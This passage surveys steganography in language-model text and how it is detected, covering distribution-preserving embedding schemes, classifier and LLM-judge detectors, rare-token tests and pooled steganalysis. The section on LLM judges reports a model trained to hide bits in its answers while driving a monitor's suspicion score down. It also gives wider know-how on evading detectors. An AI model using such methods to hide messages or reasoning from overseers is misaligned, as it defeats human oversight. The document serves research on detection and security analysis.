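Discop, which Jinyang Ding and colleagues published in 2023, makes several copies of the token intervals and rotates each by a different amount. The payload decides which copy to use, and the key supplies the random number. With two copies half a turn apart, the number 0.3 gives "clear" in the first copy and "green" in the second, so the token reveals one bit. Rotation doesn't change the width of any interval, so every token keeps its probability whichever copy the payload selects. When both copies give the same token, the sender writes it and hides nothing. If "of" had a probability of 95% after "It is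 on top", the copies would agree 90% of the time. Discop would lose capacity there but avoid the distortion that a Huffman code would cause.

Yan and Murawaki's range coding treats the whole message as one large number and narrows an interval around it with each token, much as arithmetic coding does. Before choosing each token, the program rotates the number's position within the current interval by a new random amount generated from the key. The position is then equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, whatever the message. The receiver knows the rotations and can undo them in reverse order.

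The table shows Yan and Murawaki's results for GPT-2, using 1,000 texts per scheme and random 128-bit messages.

| Scheme | What keeps the token frequencies | Divergence (bits per token) | Share of entropy used for payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | Interval widths, apart from rounding | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| ADG | Groups of nearly equal probability | 0.0002 | 81.6% |
| Meteor | A fresh mask for each token, apart from rounding | 0.042 | 72.0% |
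| iMEC | A joint distribution with the right totals | 0 | 71.4% |
| Discop | Equal interval widths in every copy | 0 | 39.3%, or 95.2% with a Huffman tree |
| Range coding | A fresh rotation for each token | 0 | 100.0% |

The zero divergences are derived from the methods' designs, not measured from their output. With Meteor's measured divergence, a warden who modelled its rounding would gain about 4 bits of evidence from 100 tokens. Pang and Bai describe Meteor as provably secure, whereas Yan and colleagues mark it in their survey as changing the distribution. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Meteor's proof covers the ideal algorithm, while the divergence was measured in a program with limited precision.

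Pang and Bai's own scheme keeps a list of up to about a million candidate messages. The sender uses the key to draw a token from the model's distribution for each candidate, then writes the token drawn for the real message. The receiver repeats the draws and discards every candidate whose token differs from the one written.

The security proof turns this procedure into ordinary sampling in stages. It first replaces the key's pseudorandom numbers with truly random ones, a change that no efficient test could detect. The candidates' tokens are then independent draws from the same distribution, so taking the real message's token is equivalent to taking one at random, or to drawing only one token.

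### Classifiers at chance

Both 2026 papers trained classifiers to separate stego text from ordinary output of the same model. Yan and Murawaki generated 5,000 pairs of texts with each of three models, matched the token counts within each pair, and set aside a fifth for testing. Three classifiers based on BERT and its retrained successor RoBERTa were 47.7% to 52.6% accurate against range coding. With one or two thousand test texts, guessing would usually score within two or three points of 50%. Three human judges, shown 250 texts of each kind, were 46.6% to 50.6% accurate.

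Perplexity didn't separate the texts either. For GPT-2, the median was 82.8 for range-coded text and 81.1 for ordinary samples. For Llama 2, the medians were 75.2 and 75.0.

Pang and Bai used 1,000 stego texts and 1,000 cover texts from each of three chat models and kept a fifth for testing. A version of TS-CSW built on BERT had average F1 scores of 50.1% to 51.2% over three runs. On the seven earlier schemes, it scored between 50.1% and 55.3%. Results typically varied by two to four points between runs. With only 400 test texts per model, a detector that was right 53% of the time could easily be mistaken for one that was guessing. F1 is also harder to interpret than accuracy, since a detector that flagged every text would usually get an F1 of 67% for the stego class.

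Unlike in most tests of older schemes, the same model wrote the texts with and without hidden messages, so the classifiers couldn't tell them apart by detecting machine authorship. The new schemes also don't truncate or flatten the model's distribution.

The tests still don't cover everything in the definition. The classifiers were given only the words, whereas the warden in the definition also knows the model. The classifiers also classified texts one at a time. If Yan and Murawaki's test texts carried 128-bit messages like those in their main experiments, they were only about 22 tokens long for GPT-2 and 36 for Llama 2.

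### The key and the end of the text

The proofs assume that the key stays secret. A warden who obtained it could run the receiver's program and see whether a valid message came out. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) describes a scheme whose receiver checks its final guesses with a 16-bit checksum. The receiver would accept a wrong message by chance at most once in 4,096 attempts, so a warden with the key would have a detector with a false positive rate below 0.03%.

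Where a text ends can also expose the sender, even if every token follows the model's distribution. Fleshman notes that arithmetic coding, Meteor and Discop stop once the whole message is embedded, while an ordinary sample stops when the model generates an end marker. Pang and Bai's definition avoids the issue by comparing outputs of the same length.

With range coding, stego texts may be detectable even when their lengths match those of ordinary samples. For a 128-bit message, the interval starts with a width of 2¹²⁸, and each token multiplies the width by that token's probability. The program stops by the time the width falls to 1, which happens when the text's total surprisal reaches 128 bits. It can stop earlier by chance, but rarely by more than a few bits. A warden who knew the model and the message length could check whether the total reached about 128 bits at the final token. Ordinary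 samples cut to the same number of tokens would have more scattered totals, so a set of unpadded stego texts should stand out.

Yan and Murawaki leave this difference out of their proof, partly because a detector couldn't efficiently compute the chance of stopping without access to the program's internal state or the model's details. But the warden in Pang and Bai's version of the game knows the model. Yan and Murawaki's classifiers had no access to the generator's probabilities, so their near-chance results are little evidence of how well this test would work. The clue would disappear if the sender let the model continue normally until it ended the text.

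STEALTH ends each text where the model would, but a long message may need more than one text. In Fleshman's main tests, 37 of 600 messages needed a second comment. If the number of comments depends on the key, Fleshman's bound limits the warden's advantage to about 6 percentage points. Fixing the number in advance removes this advantage.

### Model text among human text

A distribution-preserving scheme reproduces the model's distribution, including everything that distinguishes the model's text from human writing. If the stego text matches the model's distribution exactly, it has the same KL divergence from human text as the model's ordinary output.

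*A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (Pang, 2024) measured the effect by training detectors to separate model text from human text (movie reviews, Shakespeare and posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu). It also tested FreStega, which adjusts the model's probabilities before the embedding scheme uses them. FreStega makes the model slightly less predictable and favours words that are more common in the human texts than in the model's output. The table shows F1 scores for the TS-CSW detector.

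| Human text and model | Ordinary output | Discop | Ordinary output with FreStega | Discop with FreStega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, Llama 3 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| Shakespeare, Llama 2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| Xiaohongshu, Qwen2 | 89.1% | 87.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% |

The detector identified ordinary model output about as well as it identified Discop's stego text. It had learned to recognise text generated by the model, and the payload barely affected detection. A warden who relied on it would also flag people who had used a chatbot to write a harmless review.

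Repetition was one likely clue. In the movie reviews that Llama 3 wrote with Discop, only 13% of three-token sequences were distinct. FreStega raised this to 39%.

FreStega brings generated text closer to human posts, but the adjusted text no longer follows the original model's distribution. This makes detection harder for a warden who expects human posts. A warden who expects ordinary output from the unadjusted model and has a copy of it could use a likelihood-ratio test to accumulate evidence of the adjustment over a long text.

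### Counting the rarest tokens

The proofs for interval-based schemes usually treat numbers between 0 and 1 as if a computer could store them exactly. Ziegler and colleagues had used binary fractions of fixed precision because a naive version of arithmetic coding soon ran out of precision. With 16 bits, there are only 65,536 possible positions between 0 and 1. A token with a probability of one in a million occupies about a fifteenth of the space between two positions, so its interval usually contains no position, in which case the sender can never write that token. The problem gets worse when the coder's current interval is narrow, because the tokens then share fewer positions.

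Cao, Wang and Hu built a test on this in *Breaking the "Provable Security"* (2026). Any one of these tokens is too rare to be missed, but a vocabulary contains many thousands of them, and together they should turn up now and then. Fleshman describes how the test works:

1. Score the text with the generator and choose a very low threshold, such as a probability of 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million.
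2. Count the tokens in the text whose probability was below the threshold. Call this number N.
3. At each position, add up the probabilities of all the vocabulary's tokens below the threshold. The sum of these totals over all positions is E, the number of such tokens that ordinary sampling should produce.
4. Compare the two numbers. For rare events, chance variation is about the square root of the expected count, so the score is approximately

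$$z=\frac{E-N}{\sqrt{E}}$$

A large positive z means rare tokens are missing. The test doesn't need the key or any examples of stego text, but it does need the generator's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Fleshman reports that Cao, Wang and Hu used it to detect arithmetic coding and Meteor.

The test also needs a lot of text unless the arithmetic is very coarse. For 32-bit arithmetic coding with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Fleshman puts the total probability of the unreachable tokens at 1.7 in a million per position. If a test counted exactly those tokens and found none, it would need an expected count of 9 to reach a z of 3, which requires about 5 million tokens. It would have almost no chance of detecting a hidden message in a single comment of a few hundred tokens.

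### Fleshman's tests of STEALTH

STEALTH draws each token from the model's distribution using pseudorandom noise generated from the key, and spreads the message over many tokens so that a receiver with slightly different probabilities can still read it. Fleshman had models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families write comments on news articles. For each family, he used the detectors to compare 2,000 STEALTH comments with two sets of 2,000 ordinary comments, one drawn by the same method with fresh noise and the other by the default sampler in Hugging Face's software.

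One set of detectors used only the words of each text. It included FCN, R-BiLSTM-C, another recurrent network and a fine-tuned RoBERTa. RoBERTa's AUC was within 0.007 of 0.5 in every comparison, and the others were within 0.015. With 2,000 texts of each kind, chance alone moves an AUC up or down by about 0.01.

To check whether these detectors could detect anything, Fleshman also tested them on arithmetic coding with only 12 bits of precision, which gives the coder 4,096 positions. RoBERTa reached an AUC of 0.585 on Llama and 0.570 on Qwen, but its result on Gemma was not significant. FCN and R-BiLSTM-C didn't detect the coarse coding in any model family. This control used only 200 texts of each kind, so the networks had less training data than in the main comparison. Even so, it shows that a near-chance score from the field's standard detectors is weak evidence that a scheme is secure.

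Another set of detectors used the generator's own probabilities. For each token, Fleshman recorded the log-probability, the rank and the entropy of the distribution. Fleshman also ran the sampling step backwards by picking a random number within the token's interval, which for "green" in the pond example is between 0.75 and 0.9. If the source samples normally, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fleshman then used three kinds of classifier to look for patterns in summaries of these measurements for each comment.

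Against STEALTH, their AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.52, no further from 0.5 than when they compared the two kinds of ordinary sample. They detected 12-bit arithmetic coding in all three families, with AUCs of up to 0.67. Access to the generator therefore helped, but even this deliberately crude scheme was hard to detect from single comments.

The missing-tail test pools its counts over the whole collection, about 880,000 tokens for STEALTH and for each kind of ordinary sample. The table gives its z scores at three thresholds. Positive scores mean too few rare tokens, and negative scores too many.

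| Source of text | Below 2⁻¹⁶ | Below 2⁻²⁴ | Below 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEALTH | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Same drawing method, no payload | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Default sampler, no payload | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The test clearly detected 12-bit coding at every threshold and 16-bit coding at the lowest one, but the scores were negative because these coders produced too many of the rarest tokens. Cao, Wang and Hu's test checks for too few, but Fleshman counted a deviation in either direction as detection. A test that checked only for too few rare tokens would not have detected any of the three versions of arithmetic coding.

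Rounding probably explains the excess as well. If a program gives a token one position out of 65,536 when its true probability is 2⁻³², the token appears 65,536 times too often. Ordinary sampling would produce fewer than two tokens below 2⁻³² in the whole collection, so about two dozen would be enough to give a z of −18.5. Because so few are expected, the lowest threshold can barely reveal a shortage. Even if such tokens never appeared, z would be only about 1.3.

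The only clear shortage of rare tokens came from the default sampler, which carried no hidden message. It adds up probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic and loses some of the smallest ones. A score of 6.4 at the middle threshold means about 19 rare tokens, where accurate sampling would produce about 74. A warden who treated every shortage as a sign of hidden messages would falsely accuse people using one of the most common ways of generating text.

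The same flaw could also expose the sender. STEALTH's score of 1.6 corresponds to about 60 rare tokens, roughly three times as many as the default sampler produced. If everyone else on a forum used the default sampler, a warden with this much text could tell that one source was sampling differently. However, an innocent user with a more accurate sampler would look the same as the sender. Fleshman's proof compares STEALTH with accurate sampling from the model, so it doesn't rule out this test.

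## Large language models used as detectors, 2024–2026

A warden who lacks the generator's probabilities can try a large language model as the detector. These models have learned from far more text than any collection of labelled examples contains, so they represent language better than the small networks of 2019 and 2020. Few researchers have tried them, and Yan and colleagues count only five detectors out of 60 that can use one.

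### Three ways to use a large model

The simplest way to use a large language model as a detector is to give it the suspect text, perhaps with a few labelled examples, and ask whether the text hides a message. This requires no training and no access to the model's internals, so it works with a commercial chatbot.

Fine-tuning instead continues the training of an open model on labelled texts. Changing all the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters is expensive, so researchers usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

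$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The warden can also run an unmodified large model over the text to measure it, then pass the model's internal vectors or, as in Fleshman's tests, the probability and rank of each token to a small classifier. "The pond is green" is a normal sentence, so a model asked for a verdict would have no basis for flagging it. A classifier that received the probabilities from many such sentences could learn that "green" and "still" appear too often. How well this works depends on how closely the model's probabilities match the generator's.

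### Asking for a verdict

In 2023, Bai and colleagues gave ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asked it to classify new sentences (*Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*). The cover texts were human sentences and the stego texts were generated by GPT-2. With 32 examples, ChatGPT was 59% to 70% accurate on movie reviews and news, and 49% to 61% accurate on tweets. On reviews where arithmetic coding was used to hide the messages, it caught 93% of the stego texts but also flagged about 60% of the human ones. Llama-7B, an open model, was given no examples or training for the task and did no better than guessing. On tweets, it labelled at least 95% of both the human and the stego texts as stego.

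Chat models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers now often use them to judge whether a text looks suspicious. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) used GPT-5-mini this way in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, a study of whether models can hide messages or reasoning in ordinary answers. They showed the judge a task and an answer, and asked whether anything in the answer seemed to be there for a reason unrelated to the task. They told it to ignore mistakes and give a score from 1 to 10, and they counted a score of 3 or less as covert.

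The judge was tested on ordinary answers, answers with random values hidden in the formatting, and answers with obvious insertions. The table shows results for complete answers to real chatbot queries.

| Answer | Average score | Flagged (score above 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1 | 1% |
| Values hidden in line breaks | 1.1 | 0% |
| Values hidden in spacing | 1.4 | 3% |
| Values hidden in the formatting of whole sentences | 1.8 | 7% |
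| Values hidden in the formatting of single words | 3.7 | 36% |
| Values hidden in added interjections | 6.8 | 80% |
| Digits placed in front | 9.0 | 98% |
| Unrelated words placed in front | 9.8 | 100% |

The judge detects out-of-place material well, but it did not distinguish answers with values hidden in line breaks from ordinary ones. A short program that counted repeated spaces and blank lines would probably do much better on the spacing and line-break schemes. Schulz and colleagues say that a low score shows only that the text doesn't look out of place to a strong reader who doesn't know the scheme. A judge given the scheme could decode the values.

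The score also depends on the prompt. On one set of maths answers, inserting digits at the start gave an average score of 8.7 with the standard prompt. The same kind of insertion averaged 1.8 when the prompt asked only whether the text was being used to keep track of a running sum of bits.

A low score from the judge is even weaker evidence that a text has no hidden message if the sender's model was trained to avoid high scores. Schulz and colleagues rewarded a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for encoding five bits in its answers, and reduced the reward when the judge's score was high. The average score fell from 2.6 to 1.1, while the model learned to encode the bits almost perfectly.

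### Fine-tuned open models

*Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* also fine-tuned Llama-7B and Bloomz, another open model with about 7 billion parameters. Each training example contained a text, a question asking whether it was steganographic, and the answer. LoRA adjusted about 4 million parameters, less than 0.1% of each model and far fewer than the 110 million in the usual BERT detector, so training needed only one graphics card.

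For each source and embedding method, the researchers used 10,000 human sentences and 10,000 stego sentences from a copy of GPT-2 trained on that source. They compared the models with seven older detectors, including FCN, TS-RNN and TS-CSW. The table shows accuracy for the best older detector and for Llama, along with average perplexity. ADG (adaptive dynamic grouping) comes close to preserving the generator's distribution.

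| Stego text | Perplexity (human text in brackets) | Best older detector | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Huffman | 119 (254) | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| Reviews, arithmetic | 262 (254) | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| Reviews, ADG | 256 (254) | 73.1% | 89.2% |
| News, Huffman | 110 (254) | 79.3% | 90.0% |
| News, arithmetic | 242 (254) | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| News, ADG | 249 (254) | 72.0% | 88.5% |
| Tweets, Huffman | 635 (946) | 72.2% | 82.4% |
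| Tweets, arithmetic | 1,016 (946) | 68.3% | 79.3% |
| Tweets, ADG | 1,100 (946) | 67.2% | 78.4% |

Bloomz was two to five points less accurate than Llama but still beat every older detector. It was sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When the researchers removed the question and used 0 and 1 as the answers, Bloomz labelled every tweet as cover text, while Llama was still 80% accurate.

The gains are large, but the false positive rates are also high. Llama's precision and recall against ADG imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the human-written reviews, 13% of the news sentences and 25% of the tweets.

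### What the fine-tuned models detect

Average perplexity distinguishes only Huffman-coded text from human text. For arithmetic coding and ADG, the averages on reviews and news are within 5% of those for human text. When the researchers plotted each sentence's total log-probability against its length, Huffman text was visibly more predictable than human text, but the other two kinds had nearly the same distribution as human text. Llama must therefore have used something other than the text's overall predictability.

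Accuracy was below 80% for sentences of fewer than 10 tokens, at least 90% above 20 tokens, and 100% above 70. Among sentences of the same length, the models made more mistakes on those with lower perplexity. The researchers conclude that the models judge texts by whether they are fluent and make sense. This is plausible because GPT-2 often drifts off topic, and is more likely to do so in a longer text.

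But GPT-2 does this whether or not it is hiding a message. The older detectors lost five to nine points when the method changed from Huffman coding to ADG, which leaves far less statistical trace. Llama lost only two to four. It also transferred between arithmetic coding and ADG with almost no loss, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise GPT-2's writing. Recognising GPT-2's writing was enough to pick out the texts with hidden messages because humans had written the cover texts.

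The detector would have failed if the cover texts had been ordinary output from the model that generated the stego texts, because better language modeling doesn't help when cover and stego text have the same distribution.

The paper's test on Discop shows that detection depends heavily on the cover text. The researchers trained one general version of Llama on reviews that hid messages with arithmetic coding and tweets that hid them with Huffman coding. Without any training on Discop text, it detected 76% of that text and wrongly flagged 5.3% of human reviews, for an accuracy of 85.4%. An older detector trained on Discop text reached 76.2% accuracy.

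Because Discop preserves GPT-2's distribution, Llama should also flag about 76% of ordinary GPT-2 reviews if they end the same way. If half the cover texts came from GPT-2, the false positive rate would rise to about 41% and accuracy would fall to 68%. If all of them did, accuracy would be 50%.

The general detector also did well on some unfamiliar sources. On news, which it hadn't trained on, it was 81.0% accurate against arithmetic coding, 77.3% against Huffman coding and 81.7% against ADG. The best older detectors, trained on news, reached 71.0%, 79.3% and 72.0%. The paper's own comparison is slightly more favourable because it uses TS-CSW's results, which were not the best. However, the general detector's false positive rate ranged from 3.3% on another collection of movie reviews to 22.5% on a collection of commonsense statements, and was 12.4% on news.

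### Larger detectors against better generators

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, tested fine-tuned Llama 2 on text from a stronger generator. In generation mode, the prompt describes the task and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Classification mode drops the description and adds a new output layer, which turns the model's internal vector into a probability in a single pass. The two modes were about equally accurate, but classification took 14 minutes to train instead of 29.

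The stego text came from VAE-Stega at 5 bits per word and from LLsM, which uses a large language model fine-tuned on text written by GPT-4. The baselines were six older detectors, including GS-Llama, the fine-tuned Llama from *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, and three that used BERT.

| Stego text | Best older detector | Generation mode | Classification mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-Stega, six settings | 78.8–98.1% | 92.8–99.1% | 92.4–98.9% |
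| LLsM, six settings | 65.4–74.3% | 70.6–83.6% | 69.4–83.3% |

Llama 2 beat the older detectors in every setting. The largest gain was on tweets generated with VAE-Stega and arithmetic coding, where accuracy rose from 78.8% to 92.8%. When Tang and colleagues mixed LLsM texts made with different embedding settings, Llama 2's accuracy fell to 67% in generation mode and 68% in classification mode. This drop from its VAE-Stega results was larger than its gain over the older detectors.

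These results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the payload. Tang and colleagues don't clearly state who wrote the cover texts. If GPT-4 wrote the cover texts for LLsM, the detector could have learned to tell GPT-4's writing from that of the model that imitated it. They also trained and tested the detector on the same embedding methods, so the results don't show how well it detects methods it wasn't trained on.

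A larger detector is not necessarily more accurate. GS-Llama had about 60 times as many parameters as a standard BERT model, yet at least one BERT-based detector beat it on LLsM text in four of the six settings. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of GS-Llama's LoRA matrices. On the mixed LLsM texts, increasing the LoRA rank from 8 to 64 raised their own detector's accuracy from 58.1% to 66.7% in generation mode and from 65.4% to 67.9% in classification mode. They conclude that more trainable parameters help, but accuracy fell slightly in both modes when they increased the rank to 128.

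Replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3 added 1.2 points in generation mode and 0.3 in classification mode. The two models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is little evidence of what a much larger detector could do. Current models are far better at noticing contradictions and false claims, and would probably find more of the lapses in text from a weak generator. But a sender can also use a better generator, which would leave fewer lapses, and distribution-preserving embedding would add none.

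### Adding the conversation

*STLC-KG* (2025) attributes detectors' poor results on social media to how little information a single post contains. It combines a large language model with a commonsense knowledge graph, a database of everyday facts and how they relate, to look for logical inconsistencies.

*GSDFuse* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the surrounding conversation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that signs of a hidden message are weak and scattered across fragmented posts and complicated threads, so their detector combines several kinds of evidence. According to Yan and colleagues' survey, it uses a graph neural network without a pre-trained language model, so its advantage is meant to come from context.

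In principle, context can only help. If x is a post and c is the conversation around it, the divergence between cover and stego text splits into two parts:

$$D(P_{x,c}\|Q_{x,c}) = D(P_x\|Q_x) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,D(P_{c|x}\|Q_{c|x})$$

P describes cover text and Q describes stego text. The first term measures the evidence in the post alone, and the second measures the evidence in how the post fits its conversation. Neither term can be negative.

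Suppose 20% of genuine replies on a forum are off topic, while a sender's program that writes replies without reading the thread is off topic 80% of the time. Each reply could look normal by itself. But a detector that reads the thread gets two bits of evidence for a hidden message from each off-topic reply, and two bits against from each on-topic reply. The sender's replies provide an average of 1.2 bits of evidence each for a hidden message.

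The sender can remove this evidence by including the thread in the generator's prompt. If the embedding then preserves the model's distribution, the stego reply fits the conversation as well as the model's ordinary reply would. To measure how much context helps detect the payload itself, researchers would need cover replies that the same model wrote to the same threads.

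## Combining evidence from many texts by one source, 2006–2026

Apart from the missing-tail count, nearly all the recent tests judge one text at a time, but a sender who keeps writing gives the warden more evidence. Image researchers studied this situation first. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Andrew Ker describes a criminal who splits a secret into small pieces and hides them among the many pictures on his computer. The police seize the computer and test every picture, but even an innocent person's collection would produce false alarms, so a list of flagged pictures proves little.

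Ker named the problem each side faces. Batch steganography is the sender's problem of dividing a payload among many objects. Pooled steganalysis is the warden's problem of deciding from the whole set whether any object carries a payload. Ker argued that a large set can contain enough evidence for a false positive rate as low as one in 100,000, which a serious accusation might require, but that one picture almost never does.

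### How many texts a pooled test needs

The simplest pooled test averages the scores. Suppose a detector's scores on cover texts have a standard deviation of s, and a payload raises the mean score by d. If the texts are independent, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of s/√n. The warden sets the threshold z_a of these standard deviations above the cover mean, where a normal variable exceeds z_a with probability a, the false positive rate. To miss only a share b of stego sources, the stego mean has to lie another z_b standard deviations above the threshold. So d must equal (z_a + z_b)s/√n, which gives

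$$n = \left(\frac{(z_a+z_b)\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

For a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate, z_a is 2.33 and z_b is 1.28. If d is 0.1 times s, the warden needs about 1,300 texts. On a single text, the same detector would have an AUC of 0.53 and catch 1.3% of stego texts at the same false positive rate.

If only a tenth of the texts carry a payload, the average shift falls to 0.01s and the warden needs about 130,000 texts. About 13,000 of these carry a payload, ten times the number needed when every text does, because the other 117,000 add noise but no evidence. With a payload in every text, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to one in 100,000 raises the requirement only from 1,300 texts to about 3,100.

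A detector that barely beats chance on single texts can therefore still expose a sender who posts enough of them. Wilson and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.551 on single tweets from the automatic version of CoverTweet. If the scores were roughly normal and the tweets independent, about 400 tweets would expose the sender at the same error rates. When a person chose the paraphrases, the AUC was 0.509. If that small advantage over chance was real, it would take about 13,000 tweets.

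### Choosing a pooling rule

If a text's score rises in proportion to its payload, the average score doesn't depend on how the sender divides the payload among the texts, but the results of other ways of combining scores do. The table gives detection rates for a source with 1,000 texts, assuming normally distributed scores and a 1% false positive rate for the whole set. In every row, the scores shift by an average of 0.1 standard deviations.

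| Where the payload is | Average score | Number of scores at least 2 standard deviations above the cover mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 texts, each shifted by 0.1 standard deviations | 80% | 14% | 2% |
| 50 texts, each shifted by 2 | 80% | 98% | 45% |
| 20 texts, each shifted by 5 | 80% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The highest score is a poor way to detect a payload spread thinly across many texts, because at least one of 1,000 cover texts will often score more than 3 standard deviations above the mean by chance. To keep false positives at 1%, the warden has to ignore any score less than about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

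The detector Ker tested gave extreme scores to so many ordinary photographs that the best-fitting distribution had infinite variance. About one ordinary photograph in 5,000 scored as high as a typical one filled to capacity with hidden data, so a single full photograph could easily go unnoticed among 4,000. Extreme scores also make the average less reliable. Under the distribution Ker fitted, detecting a payload half as large would take about six times as many photographs, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

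Ker compared several rules for combining scores on sets of up to 4,000 pictures, drawn from a collection of 14,000. One rule counted the scores above zero. The sender does best against it by filling a few pictures completely, since a huge score counts no more than a slightly positive one. Another, a likelihood-ratio test, also estimated how many pictures carried a payload and how much each one held. Against this test, the sender should in theory concentrate a larger payload but spread a very small one as thinly as possible. Averaging the scores generally performed best at the set sizes tested, though the likelihood-ratio test looked likely to overtake it on larger sets.

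Counting high scores works well in the table's middle row, but the warden has to choose the cutoff without knowing how the sender spread the payload. A statistic called higher criticism tries many cutoffs and keeps the most striking result. Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, used it to find out whether someone had edited an article written by ChatGPT. They measured each sentence's log-loss under GPT-2 and converted it to a p-value, the share of ChatGPT's own sentences of similar length that score at least as high. With the n p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is

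$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_{1\le j\le n/4}\ \frac{j-n\,p_{(j)}}{\sqrt{j\,(1-j/n)}}$$

The numerator is the number of sentences with p-values up to p_(j), minus the number expected by chance. The denominator scales this excess by its expected variation. A warden could apply the formula to whole texts from one source. In the table's middle row, about 47 of the 1,000 texts would have p-values below 0.023, compared with 23 expected by chance, which gives a value of about 3.6. Searching over cutoffs raises the value needed for a positive result, so higher criticism is somewhat less sensitive than the best single cutoff would be. But it also identifies the texts that contributed most to the result, which the warden could examine more closely.

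Kashtan and Kipnis suggest Fisher's method when faint evidence is spread over many sentences. The method adds up the logarithms of all the p-values. In their experiments, they looked for edits by another author, not hidden messages.

The warden can also weight the scores before adding them up. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, show that the best rule weights each object's score by how much the payload would be expected to shift it, if the warden knows these shifts and the scores are independent and normal with equal variance. Fixed-block codes leave most of their evidence where the next word is almost certain, as after "It is on top", so a warden looking for such a code should give more weight to texts with many predictable words.

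A warden who doesn't know the sender's strategy could train the pooling rule on several strategies. In *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019) made sets of 2 to 200 images using six strategies for spreading a message across images. They turned each set's scores into a histogram and trained a classifier to recognise those from sets with hidden messages. The classifier did better than pooling by the average or maximum score, and about as well as classifiers trained for the strategy in use. But the tests used the same six strategies and the same average payload as the training, so it is unclear how well the classifier would handle a new strategy. *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025) applies transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, to the same problem of building a pooling rule.

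### Finding the unusual source

On a forum or social network, the warden may want to know which of many users is hiding messages, without having any examples of stego text. *Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) reviews methods that compare users with one another. The warden assumes that most users are innocent and looks for someone whose files differ from everyone else's.

In one method, the warden describes each image with 274 measurements and then calculates a distance between every pair of users. The distance between two users' average measurements worked best. A clustering program repeatedly merges the two closest groups of users until two groups remain, and the warden suspects the smaller one.

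Researchers tested this on seven simulated users, each with a different camera and 50 images. One user hid messages with nsF5, a method that changes the coefficients JPEG files use to store an image. When the guilty user hid 0.25 bits per non-zero coefficient in a quarter of their images, the detection method identified the right user 90.3% of the time. With 0.3 bits in 30% of the images, it was right 99.9% of the time. With 0.1 bits in a tenth of the images, it was right only 21.3% of the time even with 200 images per user, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

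The method can repeatedly accuse the same innocent people. In the test with 90.3% accuracy, it accused the wrong user in 68 of 700 trials, and every time it accused one of the same two camera owners. Their photographs were probably the most unusual even without hidden messages. On a forum, someone who posts poetry or writes in a second language might face the same risk.

Another method, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated each user is with how isolated that user's nearest neighbours are. It can handle far more users, and one study applied it to 4,000 at a time, with 200 images each. It ranks users by suspicion but doesn't set a threshold for guilt, so someone ranks first even if everyone is innocent.

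### The square-root law

Pooling also limits how much a sender can hide over time. Suppose the sender spreads M bits evenly over n texts, and each text's score shifts in proportion to the bits it carries. The average shift is then proportional to M/n, while chance variation in the average is proportional to 1/√n. The strength of the evidence depends on their ratio, M/√n. To keep the risk of detection constant, the sender can increase M only in proportion to √n. With four times as many texts, the sender can hide twice as many bits in total, or half as many per text.

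Ker's experiments fit this pattern. Pooled detection was unreliable for 10 pictures filled to 1% of capacity, 100 filled to 0.3%, and 1,000 filled to 0.1%. The total payloads equalled the capacity of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 picture. When the number of pictures grew tenfold, the total payload could therefore grow about threefold, close to the square root of ten, and detection would still be unreliable.

The limit also applies to methods other than averaging. In the first pond example, the equal-length code carried 2 bits per position. Suppose the sender uses it at a small, secretly chosen fraction ε of such positions and samples normally elsewhere. The payload averages 2ε bits per position, but the KL divergence is only about 0.27ε². Cutting the payload to a tenth therefore cuts the evidence to a hundredth.

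If the sender keeps the total divergence at 0.1 bits, Cachin's bound implies that no detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch more than about 10% of such senders. At that divergence, the sender can hide about 120 bits in 10,000 positions and about 1,200 bits in a million, so a hundred times as much text carries only ten times as much hidden information.

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a general version of the square root law for covers made of n independent random bits. The payload changes the probability of being 1 for about m of these bits. As n increases, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if m grows faster than √n, and every detector becomes arbitrarily inaccurate if m grows more slowly. Ker concludes that researchers should reconsider everything based on embedding rates. If every text leaves a little evidence, a rate that looks safe in one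 text will eventually expose the sender.

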